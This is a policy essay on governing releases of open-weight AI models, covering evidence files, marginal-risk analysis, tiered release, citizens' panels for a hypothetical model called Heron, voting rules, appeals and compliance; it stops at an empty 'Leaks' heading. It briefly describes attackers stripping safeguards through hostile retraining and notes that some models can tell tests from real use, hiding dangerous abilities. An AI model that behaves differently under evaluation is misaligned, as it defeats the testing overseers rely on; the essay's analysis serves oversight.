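In February 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, invited public comments on the risks and benefits of open weights. It received more than 300, and in July it recommended monitoring the risks without restricting open weights for the time being. The comments came from companies, researchers, campaigners and others who already cared about the subject, so they are useful as arguments but do not measure public opinion.

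A survey's wording could produce almost any answer. Many people would support making a model "free for everyone to use and study", and many would oppose putting it "permanently in the hands of anyone, including criminals", although both phrases describe the same act. A fair study would show every participant both descriptions, state which similar models are already available, and offer structured access and delay as alternatives. It would also record opinions before and after participants hear the evidence, because the body deciding on release needs to know what people think once they understand the choice.

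## Preparing the evidence on a model

People who have never studied AI can judge a release only if someone explains what the model can do and what publishing its weights would change. A panel therefore needs a file on each candidate model. The developer would supply much of the raw material, and independent experts would check it and put it into plain language.

### What belongs in the file

| Subject | What members need to know | Main uncertainty |
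|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | What attackers could do with the model in biology, chemistry or hacking after retraining it | Tests only approximate real attacks |
| Safeguards | How much time, money and skill it would take to remove them | Attackers may find easier methods after publication |
| Comparable models | What people can already do with other open-weight models, closed services and ordinary tools | A rival may publish a stronger model before the decision |
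| Benefits | Who would gain, and whether a controlled service would help them as much | Few studies measure the benefits |
| Society's defences | How well hospitals, laboratories and software makers could prevent or limit harm | Little evidence exists on how defences perform against AI-assisted attacks |

The account of dangerous capabilities should cover what the model could do after attackers retrain it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide for developers published by Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. They distinguish between attackers who are ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers who can retrain a model on a single server, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. One group can also help another,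 as when a professional team removes a model's safeguards and uploads the altered version, which ordinary users can then run without special skill.

Researchers who design protections against retraining often report that these withstand thousands of hostile training examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that when other teams attack such protections, even the best known ones hold for only several hundred training steps. Removing a protection that lasted for thousands of steps might still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Calling a safeguard "robust" could therefore mislead a panel, so the file should state how many hours and dollars it takes to remove the safeguard.

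A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can resist hostile retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may also weaken useful abilities. This defence is also incomplete. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. Testers should therefore examine a model with the documents and web access that an attacker would have.

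Most developers do not publish evidence of this kind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026 against four evaluation practices that it recommends. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests of hostile retraining before release. A release body could refuse to open a case until the developer supplies the missing test results.

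The benefits need equally specific evidence. Casper and colleagues note that gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month, but we can't tell from a download count who gained or how much. Bengio and colleagues give examples that experts could examine in a file, such as adapting a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. For each benefit, the experts should say whether it depends on having the weights. A hospital that must keep patient records on its own computers needs them, while a student who wants a cheap chatbot probably does not.

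Bengio and colleagues sort society's defences by whether they prevent a shock, keep essential services running during it, help people recover, or make society less vulnerable afterwards. Against a biological attack, for example, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, health services can detect an outbreak early, and governments can stockpile vaccines. The file should cover defences abroad as well as at home. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing the misuse of open-weight models as "a shared international interest".

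### Marginal risk, step by step

A list of a model's abilities does not show what its release would change. To answer that question, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed a method for estimating marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps, which they illustrated with the automated search for flaws in software:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. "Cyber risk" is too broad, because finding flaws and writing malicious software need separate analyses.
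2. Describe the risk without open models. Attackers had long used automated tools to find flaws.
3. Describe the existing defences. Software makers could use similar tools, pay outsiders to report flaws, and protect their systems in several layers.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used one to automate this search.
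5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Language models could also help them find flaws and recognise malicious software.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. But the method does not always favour release. The same steps led to the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce than photo-editing software had, there were already real victims, and good defences were hard to find.

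The conclusion about cyber risk has held up poorly, as GLM-5.3's success in attacking Firefox showed. This does not discredit the method, because Kapoor and colleagues stated the assumptions their answer depended on. But an estimate of marginal risk can go out of date within months, so experts should repeat the comparison shortly before the panel decides.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They were careful not to call those studies wrong. An incomplete study does not establish whether open models add risk.

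They do not present the method as a complete guide to release decisions. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks or to count what people lose when a model stays closed, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### One model, two verdicts

The choice of comparison can determine whether a model looks dangerous. Suppose a model completes 62 of 100 simulated cyberattacks after hostile retraining. The release body has set its capability threshold, the score at which a model counts as high-risk, at 50.

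| Comparison | Score | Difference | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body's threshold | 50 | +12 | High risk |
| Best existing open-weight model, retrained in the same way | 60 | +2 | Little added risk |
| The same existing model, as its developer released it | 45 | +17 | Considerable added risk |
| Best open-weight model from two years earlier | 20 | +42 | Very large increase |

The model is high-risk in absolute terms because attackers could do serious damage with it, but it is low-risk compared with the best retrained rival, which already lets them do almost the same damage. Comparing the retrained model with the rival as its developer released it is misleading, because attackers could retrain the rival too. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models had a similar flaw.

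Even the fair comparison offers limited reassurance. With 100 tasks, chance alone could shift the difference by about 14 points in either direction, so the new model's two-point lead could really be a 16-point lead. Reducing that margin to about 4 points would take roughly 1,200 tasks, if the models' results are independent. Even a small average difference can matter a great deal if the new model succeeds at an essential stage of an attack where every earlier model failed. Tse and colleagues recommend paying particular attention to such bottlenecks.

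### When small increases add up

The gpt-oss case raises the worry that small increases in risk can add up, and Bengio and colleagues share it. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 30 on the same test, and the body approves any model that adds no more than 5 points. If each new model scores 3 points higher than the last, the body approves them all, including the seventh, which scores 51 and exceeds the threshold.

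A defender of marginal risk can reply that refusing the seventh model would achieve little, because attackers would still have the sixth, which scores 48. The refusal would also penalise one developer for a danger that six earlier releases had mostly created. Defences may also have improved, so that a model scoring 51 would do less harm now than at the start.

This reply is good for a developer, which cannot control what its rivals publish, but weaker for a body that approved all seven models and could have slowed the series. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative gains should change the threshold. A release body could also compare each model with the best one from a fixed date, such as two years earlier. If a model was only slightly better than its current rivals but far better than the older one, the panel would examine the whole series before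 approving another increase.

### Tiers and zones

A safety threshold is useful only if it determines what happens to a model that exceeds it. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered scheme in which developers may open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Anyone could still download most models. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let only verified researchers download it, much as the medical database UK Biobank limits access to its data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that prevents them from copying the weights. If no tier was safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

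They set no numerical thresholds, but want AI safety institutes such as AISI to develop them with specialists in fields like biology and chemical weapons. Developers would apply the resulting standards, and governments would turn them into policy. The wider public would learn about the risks and prepare for them, but would not help choose the thresholds.

Özcan and colleagues illustrate the need for common standards with two models from 2025. Anthropic judged that its closed Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so the scores do not establish that R1 was equally dangerous, but neither company had to explain the difference to anyone.

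Tse and colleagues offer a more detailed procedure, which runs from identifying risks to assigning responsibility for them after release. It uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings, both taken from a companion framework. To decide whether a model has crossed a line, the developer considers four things together, with no formula for combining them: what the model can do at worst, who might misuse it, where people might deploy it, and how well society could withstand the harm.

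The result places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. A developer can publish a green model in full, should restrict a yellow one or release it in stages, and should suspend the release of a red one. Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 is the example of a staged release. Selected security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

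The framework sets lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, to make up for the loss of monitoring. For example, if monitoring stops four out of five attempts at misuse, five times as many people can try to misuse a closed model before the same number succeed as with an open-weight model.

A test based on society's ability to withstand harm is harder to apply. A model might be tolerable in a country with well-protected hospitals and dangerous in one without them, but its weights would be available in both. A cautious developer would judge the release by the less protected country, but Tse and colleagues do not require this.

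They also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the closed frontier, with only light checks for models well below it. This approach could give too little testing to a model that trails the best closed services by several months but is still the most dangerous one that anybody can download and modify.

| Approach | What it measures | Where it sets thresholds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
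| Marginal risk (Kapoor and colleagues) | Harm that a release adds to existing risk | Sets none | Names nobody |
| Tiered release (Özcan and colleagues) | Capability in specific threat scenarios, and evidence of safety | Leaves them to safety institutes and specialists | Developers, under outside standards |
| Three zones (Tse and colleagues) | Worst-case capability, likely misuse and society's defences | Red and yellow lines, applied by overall judgement | The developer |

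None of these approaches gives ordinary citizens a part in the decision. A release body could still use them to prepare its evidence, and let a panel make the judgements that the approaches leave to developers and specialists.

### Dividing the work between experts and citizens

Experts should estimate what would happen under each option, and citizens should judge which risks are acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, provides about as complete an expert assessment as possible. Bengio and colleagues confirm that open weights widen access and that their safeguards are easier to remove. They also find that hosting sites can hinder casual misuse by taking a model down. Attackers may also be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. The report advises developers not to publish weights without tests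 that account for hostile retraining. Bengio and colleagues think the benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, but they say this depends on the decision-makers' tolerance for risk.

For the hypothetical cyber model, experts might estimate that full publication would help 2,000 clinics and cause between zero and four additional serious attacks on hospitals a year. They might estimate that a controlled service would help 1,200 clinics and cause at most one additional attack a year. Members could then discuss whether helping another 800 clinics was worth the additional danger.

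But experts make value judgements before citizens see such figures. The experts who set the threshold at 50 decided how many useful models to risk blocking to catch a dangerous one. Those who chose the best current rival as the comparison decided that the danger from earlier releases would not count against this release.

Experts also choose which harms to study. Tse and colleagues leave the loss of human control over AI out of their list of risks from open release because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Their focus on better-supported dangers is reasonable, but a panel might still want to hear about a poorly understood risk, because nobody could reverse the release if the experts were wrong.

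Averages can conceal another choice. A 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people and a certainty of 100 deaths both average 100 deaths. Many people would consider the small chance of a catastrophe worse, and others would not. An expert who reports only the average treats the two as equal without consulting anyone about that choice.

A report's emphasis can also affect which policy a panel favours. Özcan and colleagues compare reports on AI and biology by the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Both teams agreed that AI at the time could not create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. The National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools, while RAND examined general language models and conveyed much more urgency. A panel might favour continued monitoring if it read only the National Academies' report, but prevention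 if it read only RAND's.

A release body can make many of these choices public. Citizens could set the threshold and the comparisons before a case begins, when nobody knows which developer will benefit. The file could then give the results under each comparison, with a range for every estimate and the experts' individual views where they disagree. Citizens would still need experts to explain what a threshold means in practice, so the two roles would not be fully separate. Even so, members would know which parts of the file they were free to reject.

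### Checking the developer's evidence

The developer usually has the model, computing power and staff for testing long before anyone outside does. Because it also has an interest in the result, outside examiners should repeat at least some of the tests, and they need the weights to do this properly. Tse and colleagues explain that questioning an unmodified model shows only the minimum harm a modified version might do. According to Bengio and colleagues, some models can also tell a test from real use, so testing may miss a dangerous ability.

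Repeating every test could take months. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends comparing how much an evaluation reveals with the burden it places on the developer, and choosing a less burdensome one if it is equally effective. Examiners could begin with the few tests that might change the outcome. For gpt-oss, the biology result may have depended on one such test, which covered errors in laboratory procedures. Examiners should test the exact version the developer intends to upload, since a change in a model's training or tools can make earlier results unreliable.

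Developers may object that the file would reveal trade secrets. This objection is weaker for open weights than for closed models, because anyone can run the same tests once the developer publishes the weights. But the training data and methods can stay private after publication, and rivals could profit from them. Examiners could study these under a confidentiality agreement, provided they may publish their conclusions without the developer's approval. METR did not have that freedom when it reviewed the gpt-oss tests. If the panel refuses a release, the body may need to withhold some detailed results, since rivals could otherwise learn about a model they could not test themselves.

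### Findings too dangerous to circulate

Some test results would help attackers if the panel's file included them in full. Suppose testers find that a retrained model can correct a mistake that has so far prevented novices from making a toxin. Panel members need to know that the model removes an important obstacle, but not what the mistake is or how to correct it.

A small group of experts with security clearance could read the full results and write a summary. For each finding, they would describe the type of harm, the skill an attacker would still need, how the model compares with existing ones, and how confident they are. A second cleared group, chosen by a different organisation, would check the summary and record any disagreement. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar role for safety institutes, which would work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies and turn secret findings into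 guidance that others can use.

This protects the dangerous details but makes the process considerably less open. Members can question the experts but cannot check their answers, and outside critics cannot correct errors in evidence they have not seen. Requiring clearance also leaves fewer experts to choose from. Governments grant it mainly to their own citizens, and a government that wanted its leading developer to publish could favour experts who agreed. Although the panel would be independent of the developer, it would rely heavily on the people who wrote the summary.

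Part of this problem is avoidable. The experts can list every omission with its reason, so that embarrassing results are not withheld as "too dangerous to publish". Critics of the release can nominate one of the cleared experts, and members can send written questions to both groups. Each omission should have a review date. Details of a software flaw can usually be published once the software's makers have fixed it and users have installed the update. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous may have to stay secret for decades, so in some biological cases the public may never be able to judge whether the panel received good advice.

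## Taking the decision, and what follows it

Once a panel has its evidence file, it has to decide before events make its decision irrelevant. In this hypothetical case, the cyber model is called Heron and its American developer is Northgate. Northgate has promised that if a model reaches the release body's threshold of 50 on the cyber test, it will keep the weights private until the body rules on the model. Heron scores 62 after hostile retraining, two points more than the best existing open-weight model. A Chinese competitor will probably publish a comparable model within five months.

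### Heron's case, from trigger to hearing

On day 0, Northgate announces that it wants to publish Heron's weights, independent examiners confirm the score, and the case opens automatically. Within a week the convener publishes the remit: "How widely, if at all, may Northgate share Heron, given who would gain and what attackers could do with it?"

The wording follows advice from the newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian organisation that runs citizens' juries. The foundation recommends that a remit be brief, include the trade-off, and avoid yes-or-no questions. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who analysed 289 deliberative processes from 1986 to 2019 for the OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, reproduce this advice. They also reproduce a list from the Kettering Foundation, an American research organisation, which advises against public deliberation on matters that are solely technical,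 need only a yes or no, or require an immediate response. The AI & Democracy Foundation accepts yes-or-no questions. Avoiding them is better here, because a member who wants a three-month delay would otherwise have to choose between two answers she thinks are wrong.

Most processes in the OECD data took six or seven months. Recruitment by two-stage lottery took three to eight weeks, and almost all organisers who reported their preparation time needed at least five weeks. At that speed, the Chinese competitor could publish first. Heron's release body therefore keeps a pool of volunteers, a standard question and a standard format for the evidence file, which shortens the process to 12 weeks.

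| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Examiners confirm the score and the case opens |
| 1–7 | Outsiders comment on the remit, and a lottery selects 100 members from the pool |
| 1–35 | Examiners repeat the decisive tests and write the evidence file |
| 36–40 | Members read the file |
| 41–42 | Experts explain the file and answer questions |
| 48–49 | Members hear from both sides |
| 55–56 | Members deliberate and take a provisional vote |
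| 62–63 | Members deliberate again and take the final vote |
| 70 | The body publishes the verdict and the reasons |
| 70–84 | Anyone with standing may appeal, and nobody may upload the weights |

The members meet for eight days. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* recommends at least four full days in person. The average citizens' jury lasts 4.1 days, while the average citizens' assembly lasts 18.8 days over almost a year. DemocracyNext's *End of Life Citizens’ Assembly Concludes with 92% Consensus* describes a French assembly on end-of-life care in which 184 people met for 27 days over four months. Eight days is probably enough to consider one model with a prepared file, but it leaves little time to correct a misunderstanding. Meeting online might not be quicker. In the collection by Barry and colleagues, Peter MacLeod recounts that a Canadian assembly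 planned for six days took 32 sessions after the pandemic forced it online in 2020.

The French assembly cost about €5 million, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Citizens’ Convention in France 2022–2023*, or roughly €1,000 per member per day. Citizens' juries are cheaper. Česnulaitytė's *Key trends* gives an average cost of about €67,000 and an average size of 34 people, which works out at about €480 per member per day. At these rates, 100 members meeting for eight days would cost between €380,000 and €800,000. Heron may need more, since Ireland's assembly on drug use met six times and cost €1.6 million, according to Echo Live's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal*. A sensible budget for Heron's panel would therefore be €0.4 million to €1.6 million, plus the cost of the technical tests.

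The hearings follow a common pattern, described in a Scottish Parliament paper, in which campaigners from each side present their arguments and answer questions before the members deliberate among themselves. Northgate and a critic of the release get equal time. Members also hear from a rural clinic that would run Heron on its own computers, a hospital that criminals have attacked, a developer of open-source security tools, and witnesses the members have chosen. Only 35% of the processes for which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had data on learning gave members the right to request information and invite speakers.

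### The possible verdicts

The panel can choose among five verdicts:

- Release: Northgate may publish the weights as soon as the appeal period ends.
- Delay: Northgate waits for a fixed period while testing continues, and may then publish unless the tests reveal a new danger.
- Staged release: software makers and hospital security teams first use Heron through a controlled service. Approved researchers then receive the weights, and the public receives them last. The body checks the results before each step.
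- Structured access: the weights stay private, and Northgate offers Heron as a service on terms the panel has approved.
- Refusal: the weights stay private, and the panel approves no other form of access. Northgate may still sell access if its commitment covers only the weights.

Each member secretly marks the widest access they can accept. The panel then adopts the widest access that enough members accept. The votes below are invented.

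| Widest access accepted | Members | Members who accept at least this much access |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 38 | 38 |
| Delay | 14 | 52 |
| Staged release | 17 | 69 |
| Structured access | 22 | 91 |
| Refusal | 9 | 100 |

The verdict is delay under a simple majority, staged release if wider access needs two-thirds of the votes, and structured access if it needs 80%. Because the same 100 ballots can produce three different verdicts, the body must set the voting rule before the case opens.

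### What each voting rule favours

A simple majority sets the same threshold for both sides, which makes sense if a wrongful release and a wrongful refusal are about equally bad. Requiring two-thirds for release favours caution, because 34 members out of 100 can block it. Requiring two-thirds for refusal would favour the developer in the same way.

The effect is large even when the public clearly leans towards release. The next table shows the chance that a random panel of 100 approves release by a simple majority (at least 51 votes) or by two-thirds (at least 67), if the only options are release and no release.

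| Share of the informed public in favour | Simple majority | Two-thirds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 55% | 82% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 9% |
| 70% | Over 99.9% | 78% |

A two-thirds rule almost eliminates releases that the informed public opposes, but it also blocks most releases that 60% of the public would support. That is a serious drawback when a model poses only modest danger, but it may be acceptable when a model might help attackers shut down hospitals, since the body can reverse a refusal later.

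Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report a common rule of thumb that about 80% of members should be able to live with a recommendation. This is a weaker test than requiring 80% to prefer it. In the French assembly, 92% approved the final report, but only 76% voted to introduce assisted suicide or euthanasia under strict conditions, so that proposal would have failed if it had needed 80%. A release body that reports "92% agreement" should therefore say what the members agreed to.

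Whoever sets the threshold for a vote can also use it to protect the status quo. In British Columbia, a citizens' assembly proposed a new voting system in 2004. The government required 60% support in a referendum, and the proposal fell just short. In a vote on open weights, a high threshold makes release less likely if the question is whether to publish the weights, and more likely if the question is whether to withhold them.

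The body also needs a default if the panel deadlocks or misses its deadline. A default of "no release" prevents anyone from publishing a dangerous model just because the process broke down, but it gives opponents a reason to stall. If the default is release, the developer has a reason to withhold documents until time runs out. "No release" is safer, provided the body must replace a failed panel within, say, 30 days and cannot extend the case indefinitely.

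After the members vote, the body publishes the count and the reasons. In Ireland, assembly members vote after roundtable discussions and the assembly then drafts a report for parliament, according to SDG16+, a website on peaceful and inclusive societies. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė write that staff wrote one Irish assembly's reports with input from members, and that the whole group then had to approve them. Heron's body does the same, and its report explains which benefits and dangers persuaded the majority, includes a minority report by the dissenters, and states what evidence would justify a different verdict.

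### What waiting is worth

The members also have to judge whether a delay would do more good than harm. Suppose publishing Heron yields one unit of benefit a month for 24 months, until newer models replace it. If Heron is dangerous, publishing it also causes 100 units of harm. Northgate could first spend three months on further tests, which catch 80% of dangerous models and raise no false alarms. Let p be the chance that Heron is dangerous.

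Publishing now is worth 24 − 100p. If Northgate waits, a safe Heron yields 21 months of benefit. A dangerous Heron has a one-in-five chance of passing the tests, in which case it yields the same benefit but causes 100 units of harm. If it fails, it stays private and yields nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 21(1 − p) + 0.2p(21 − 100), or 21 − 36.8p. Waiting is better than publishing now when 63.2p is greater than 3, which means when p exceeds about 4.7%.

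| Chance that Heron is dangerous | Publish now | Test for three months first | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22.0 | 20.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 14.0 | 17.3 | 0 |
| 30% | −6.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 60% | −36.0 | −1.1 | 0 |

The threshold is low because losing three months matters little compared with 100 units of harm. Above about 57%, refusal is best because the tests miss too many dangerous models.

The result can reverse if an equivalent model is already public. Attackers could already use that model, so publishing Heron might add only 10 units of harm. Publishing now would then be worth 24 − 10p and waiting 21 − 18.8p, so publishing now would be better at every value of p. Even if Heron were certain to be dangerous (p = 1), its release would do 14 units more good than harm.

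That conclusion assumes that the equivalent model reduces the harm from Heron's release by 90% without reducing the benefit. But clinics can download the equivalent model too. If the benefit also falls by 90%, the ratio of benefit to harm is unchanged and the threshold returns to 4.7%. A developer that relies on marginal risk should therefore have to show marginal benefit as well, for instance that Heron runs on cheaper computers than the equivalent model does.

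In Heron's actual case, the existing model's score of 60 suggests that the added harm would be small, but a test with 100 tasks cannot rule out a much larger lead. If experts thought 10 and 100 units of added harm equally likely, the average would be 55 and the threshold would rise to about 11%. A controlled service would lower the threshold again. If it could give 1,200 of the 2,000 clinics what they need during the three months, the loss from waiting would fall from 3 units to 1.2, and with 100 units of harm the threshold would be about 1.9%.

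Weaker or slower tests make waiting less attractive. If they caught only half of dangerous models, the threshold would be 7.6%, and if they took six months, it would be 9.1%. If they caught 80% but also wrongly blocked one safe model in ten, it would be 7.8%. Nobody has measured how reliably such tests catch dangerous models, so experts should show members the result for several detection rates. Members would have to decide for themselves how many months of benefit to clinics would make up for a successful attack on a hospital, because that is a value judgement.

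### Four ways to convene a panel

Heron's body draws a new panel for each case. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* lists other possibilities, and each suits a different number of cases.

| Arrangement | Wait before members can start | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New panel for each case | Three to eight weeks for recruitment, or about a week with a pool of volunteers | Nobody can lobby the members in advance | Every panel has to learn the basics |
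| Quarterly meeting | Up to 13 weeks, about six and a half on average | Developers can plan around a known date | A model that just misses a meeting loses months |
| Standing panel | A few days | Members gain experience | Developers know whom to court |
| One panel for rules, another for cases | None for the rules, about a week for a case | The people who write a rule do not know whom it will affect | The second panel may misread the first |

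Permanent bodies are becoming more common. Bürgerrat's *Catching the deliberative wave* cites the 24-member assembly in Ostbelgien as an example of this shift away from one-off projects. Česnulaitytė expects a single panel to cost more if organisers set it up from scratch than if an institution already exists. A standing panel would therefore probably be the cheapest choice if there were several cases a year.

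In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a standing council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions for AI models, and a developer would have to train a model under one of them to win federal contracts that require it. CAISI would evaluate the resulting models and could call the council back when capabilities changed. Frazier does not propose that the council approve releases, but a similar briefing would also help members of a release panel. After a year, panel members would understand a fine-tuning test much better than Heron's members could after two days.

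Two-year terms would also give companies plenty of time to befriend the members. One compromise would be to replace a quarter of a standing panel every six months and to draw the members for each case by lot the week before it starts. If the panel had 200 members and each case needed 100, a developer would not know until that week which half would hear its case.

### General rules or rulings on single models

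A panel could also set the rules and leave staff to apply them. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. In an emergency, officials should act within limits that an assembly helped set in advance.

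The point about emergencies is convincing. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September in which an automatic kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. No panel could have met in that time. But a decision on Heron is rarely so urgent, since the weights are still private. The decision combines a technical question (what attackers could do with the model) with a question of values (whether the benefits justify the danger). Xiyue's argument gives good reason to keep the technical question away from the panel, but it does not show that citizens should avoid ruling on a single model once experts have answered that question.

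General rules have practical advantages. Developers know them before they spend money on training, and members write them without knowing which company will benefit. They are also cheaper. Ten cases like Heron's would cost €4 million to €8 million at the French and jury rates, while a single rule-making assembly might cost about as much as the average Irish one, almost €1.4 million. Mc Donagh reports in *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal* that five Irish assemblies have cost more than €6.8 million in total since 2016.

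But rules have to cover models that nobody has seen yet. A rule that forbids any release above 50 would block Heron even if ten equally dangerous models were already public. A rule that permits releases "with little added risk" avoids this problem but leaves the real decision to the staff who interpret "little". Rules on cyber capability can also become obsolete within a year. Members may accept an abstract rule that they would reject if they knew which hospital it would endanger or which clinic it would leave without a tool.

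The best arrangement probably combines general rules with case-by-case decisions. Once a year, an assembly sets two lines, say at 50 and 80 on the cyber test. Developers may publish models below the lower line without a hearing, and models above the upper line stay private until the rules change. Only models between the lines, such as Heron, go to a case panel. Experts can recall the assembly early if capabilities jump, as in Frazier's scheme, and a new panel reviews a sample of past decisions every year. These reviews cannot undo a bad release, but they can correct the lines, reopen refusals and reveal whether staff have been approving models without proper scrutiny.

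### The same model inside a company

Suppose Northgate had made no commitment and used a process like OpenAI's, in which staff test the model, an internal group advises and the chief executive decides.

| | Northgate alone | Release body |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Possibly a few days after testing ends | 12 weeks from announcement to earliest upload |
| Information | Everything about the model, its training and its successors | Examiners' tests, Northgate's evidence and outside witnesses |
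| Incentives | Sales, investors, rivalry and reputation | No sales to protect, but members share few of the losses if they are too cautious |
| Reasons given | Whatever Northgate chooses to publish | Votes, reasons and dissents, apart from dangerous details |
| Accountability | Executives answer to the board and investors | The body answers to courts or lawmakers, but its members go home |

Northgate would be faster and better informed. Its engineers might know, for example, that a small change in training had made one dangerous skill unreliable, which outside examiners could miss. They could also stop a release on the day they discovered a fault. Speed matters less if the company needs months for its own tests, because a panel can do much of its work during that time.

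The release body has an advantage over Northgate's executives in its incentives and in giving reasons. If the Chinese competitor were about to publish, the executives would have a strong motive to see Heron's two-point lead as small. They might still choose staged release, as the panel did. But the following week they could cancel the check that comes before the second stage, and outsiders might never learn why.

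Northgate's rivals also have reason to care whether it can reverse the verdict. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which every hunter does best if all cooperate, but each settles for a hare if he expects another to leave. Developers might likewise slow down together if each could see the others doing so. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators who are engaged by the labs and apply the labs' own thresholds cannot provide that assurance. A verdict that Northgate could not reverse would be more credible to a competitor, though a foreign government might still suspect an American panel of protecting American interests.

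Neither process is fully accountable. Shareholders can replace executives who misjudge a release, but the victims of an attack usually cannot, and nobody can vote out the members of Heron's panel.

### Appeals

Northgate, the witnesses, and organisations that represent affected people have 14 days to appeal against the verdict on Heron. They may argue that a panel member had a financial interest, that the operator broke its rules, or that the file contained an error large enough to affect the result. They may not appeal just because they would have weighed the benefits differently. If they could, the losing side would appeal every time, and the appeal judges would in effect replace the panel.

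Three people with legal experience, none of whom worked on the case, decide within another 14 days whether there was a serious error. If there was, a new panel hears the corrected evidence. The three reviewers do not choose a verdict, because nobody selected them to represent the public.

Northgate must keep the weights private until the appeal ends, even if the verdict was to release them. An appeal would otherwise be pointless, because the new panel could not recall the weights. Opponents can easily use this rule to delay a release, so the judges should be able to dismiss a weak appeal within two or three days. By the measure used above, each extra month reduces the benefit by one unit.

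### Reopening a refusal

The body should review a refusal every six months so that it does not become permanent by neglect. It should review it earlier if a developer publishes a comparable model, defenders fix the software flaws that made the model dangerous, or Northgate finds a safeguard that survives hostile retraining. The American biosecurity board likewise reconsidered the bird flu papers when it had new information.

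If a comparable model becomes public, that should be enough to reopen the case but not to decide it, because Heron may still be better at one crucial stage of an attack. It would also help to let Northgate reapply within six months only if it has new evidence, since a developer that could apply every week might eventually get a favourable panel by luck. If each panel had a 13% chance of wrongly approving the model, the chance that at least one of five would do so would be about 50%.

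The body can also reopen an approval, but only before the upload. Northgate should therefore have to report any serious test result it gets between the approval and the upload, and one official should be able to suspend the release for a week while examiners look at the result.

### Checking that the developer complies

If the panel permits a release, examiners have to confirm that Northgate uploads the model they tested. They can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different code. Examiners record the code for the approved version and compare it with the code for the public version.

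Staged release and structured access require continuing checks. Examiners need to see who has access, how many harmful requests the service has blocked, and whether anyone has copied the weights. Northgate should publish its progress on each condition after three months and again after a year. Paris has a similar rule for its citizens' assembly, whose bill on homelessness came with a commitment to review progress after one year.

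Evidence from elsewhere is fairly encouraging but limited. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found data on implementation for only 55 processes. In 76% of these, the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in 11% they carried out none. Authorities that ignored their panels may have been less likely to keep records, so the true rate of implementation is probably lower. The authorities were also mostly governments acting on advice, and a company with a valuable model might behave differently.

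A federal law could make checks on American developers compulsory. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Obernolte and Trahan, published a draft bill that would require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors. The auditors would assess whether a developer followed its own safety framework and whether its precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the draft did not force companies to obey the auditors, but that an aide to Trahan promised the introduced version would. If it does, auditors could enforce the conditions in a panel's verdict, provided the developer had written them into its framework.

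### Leaks

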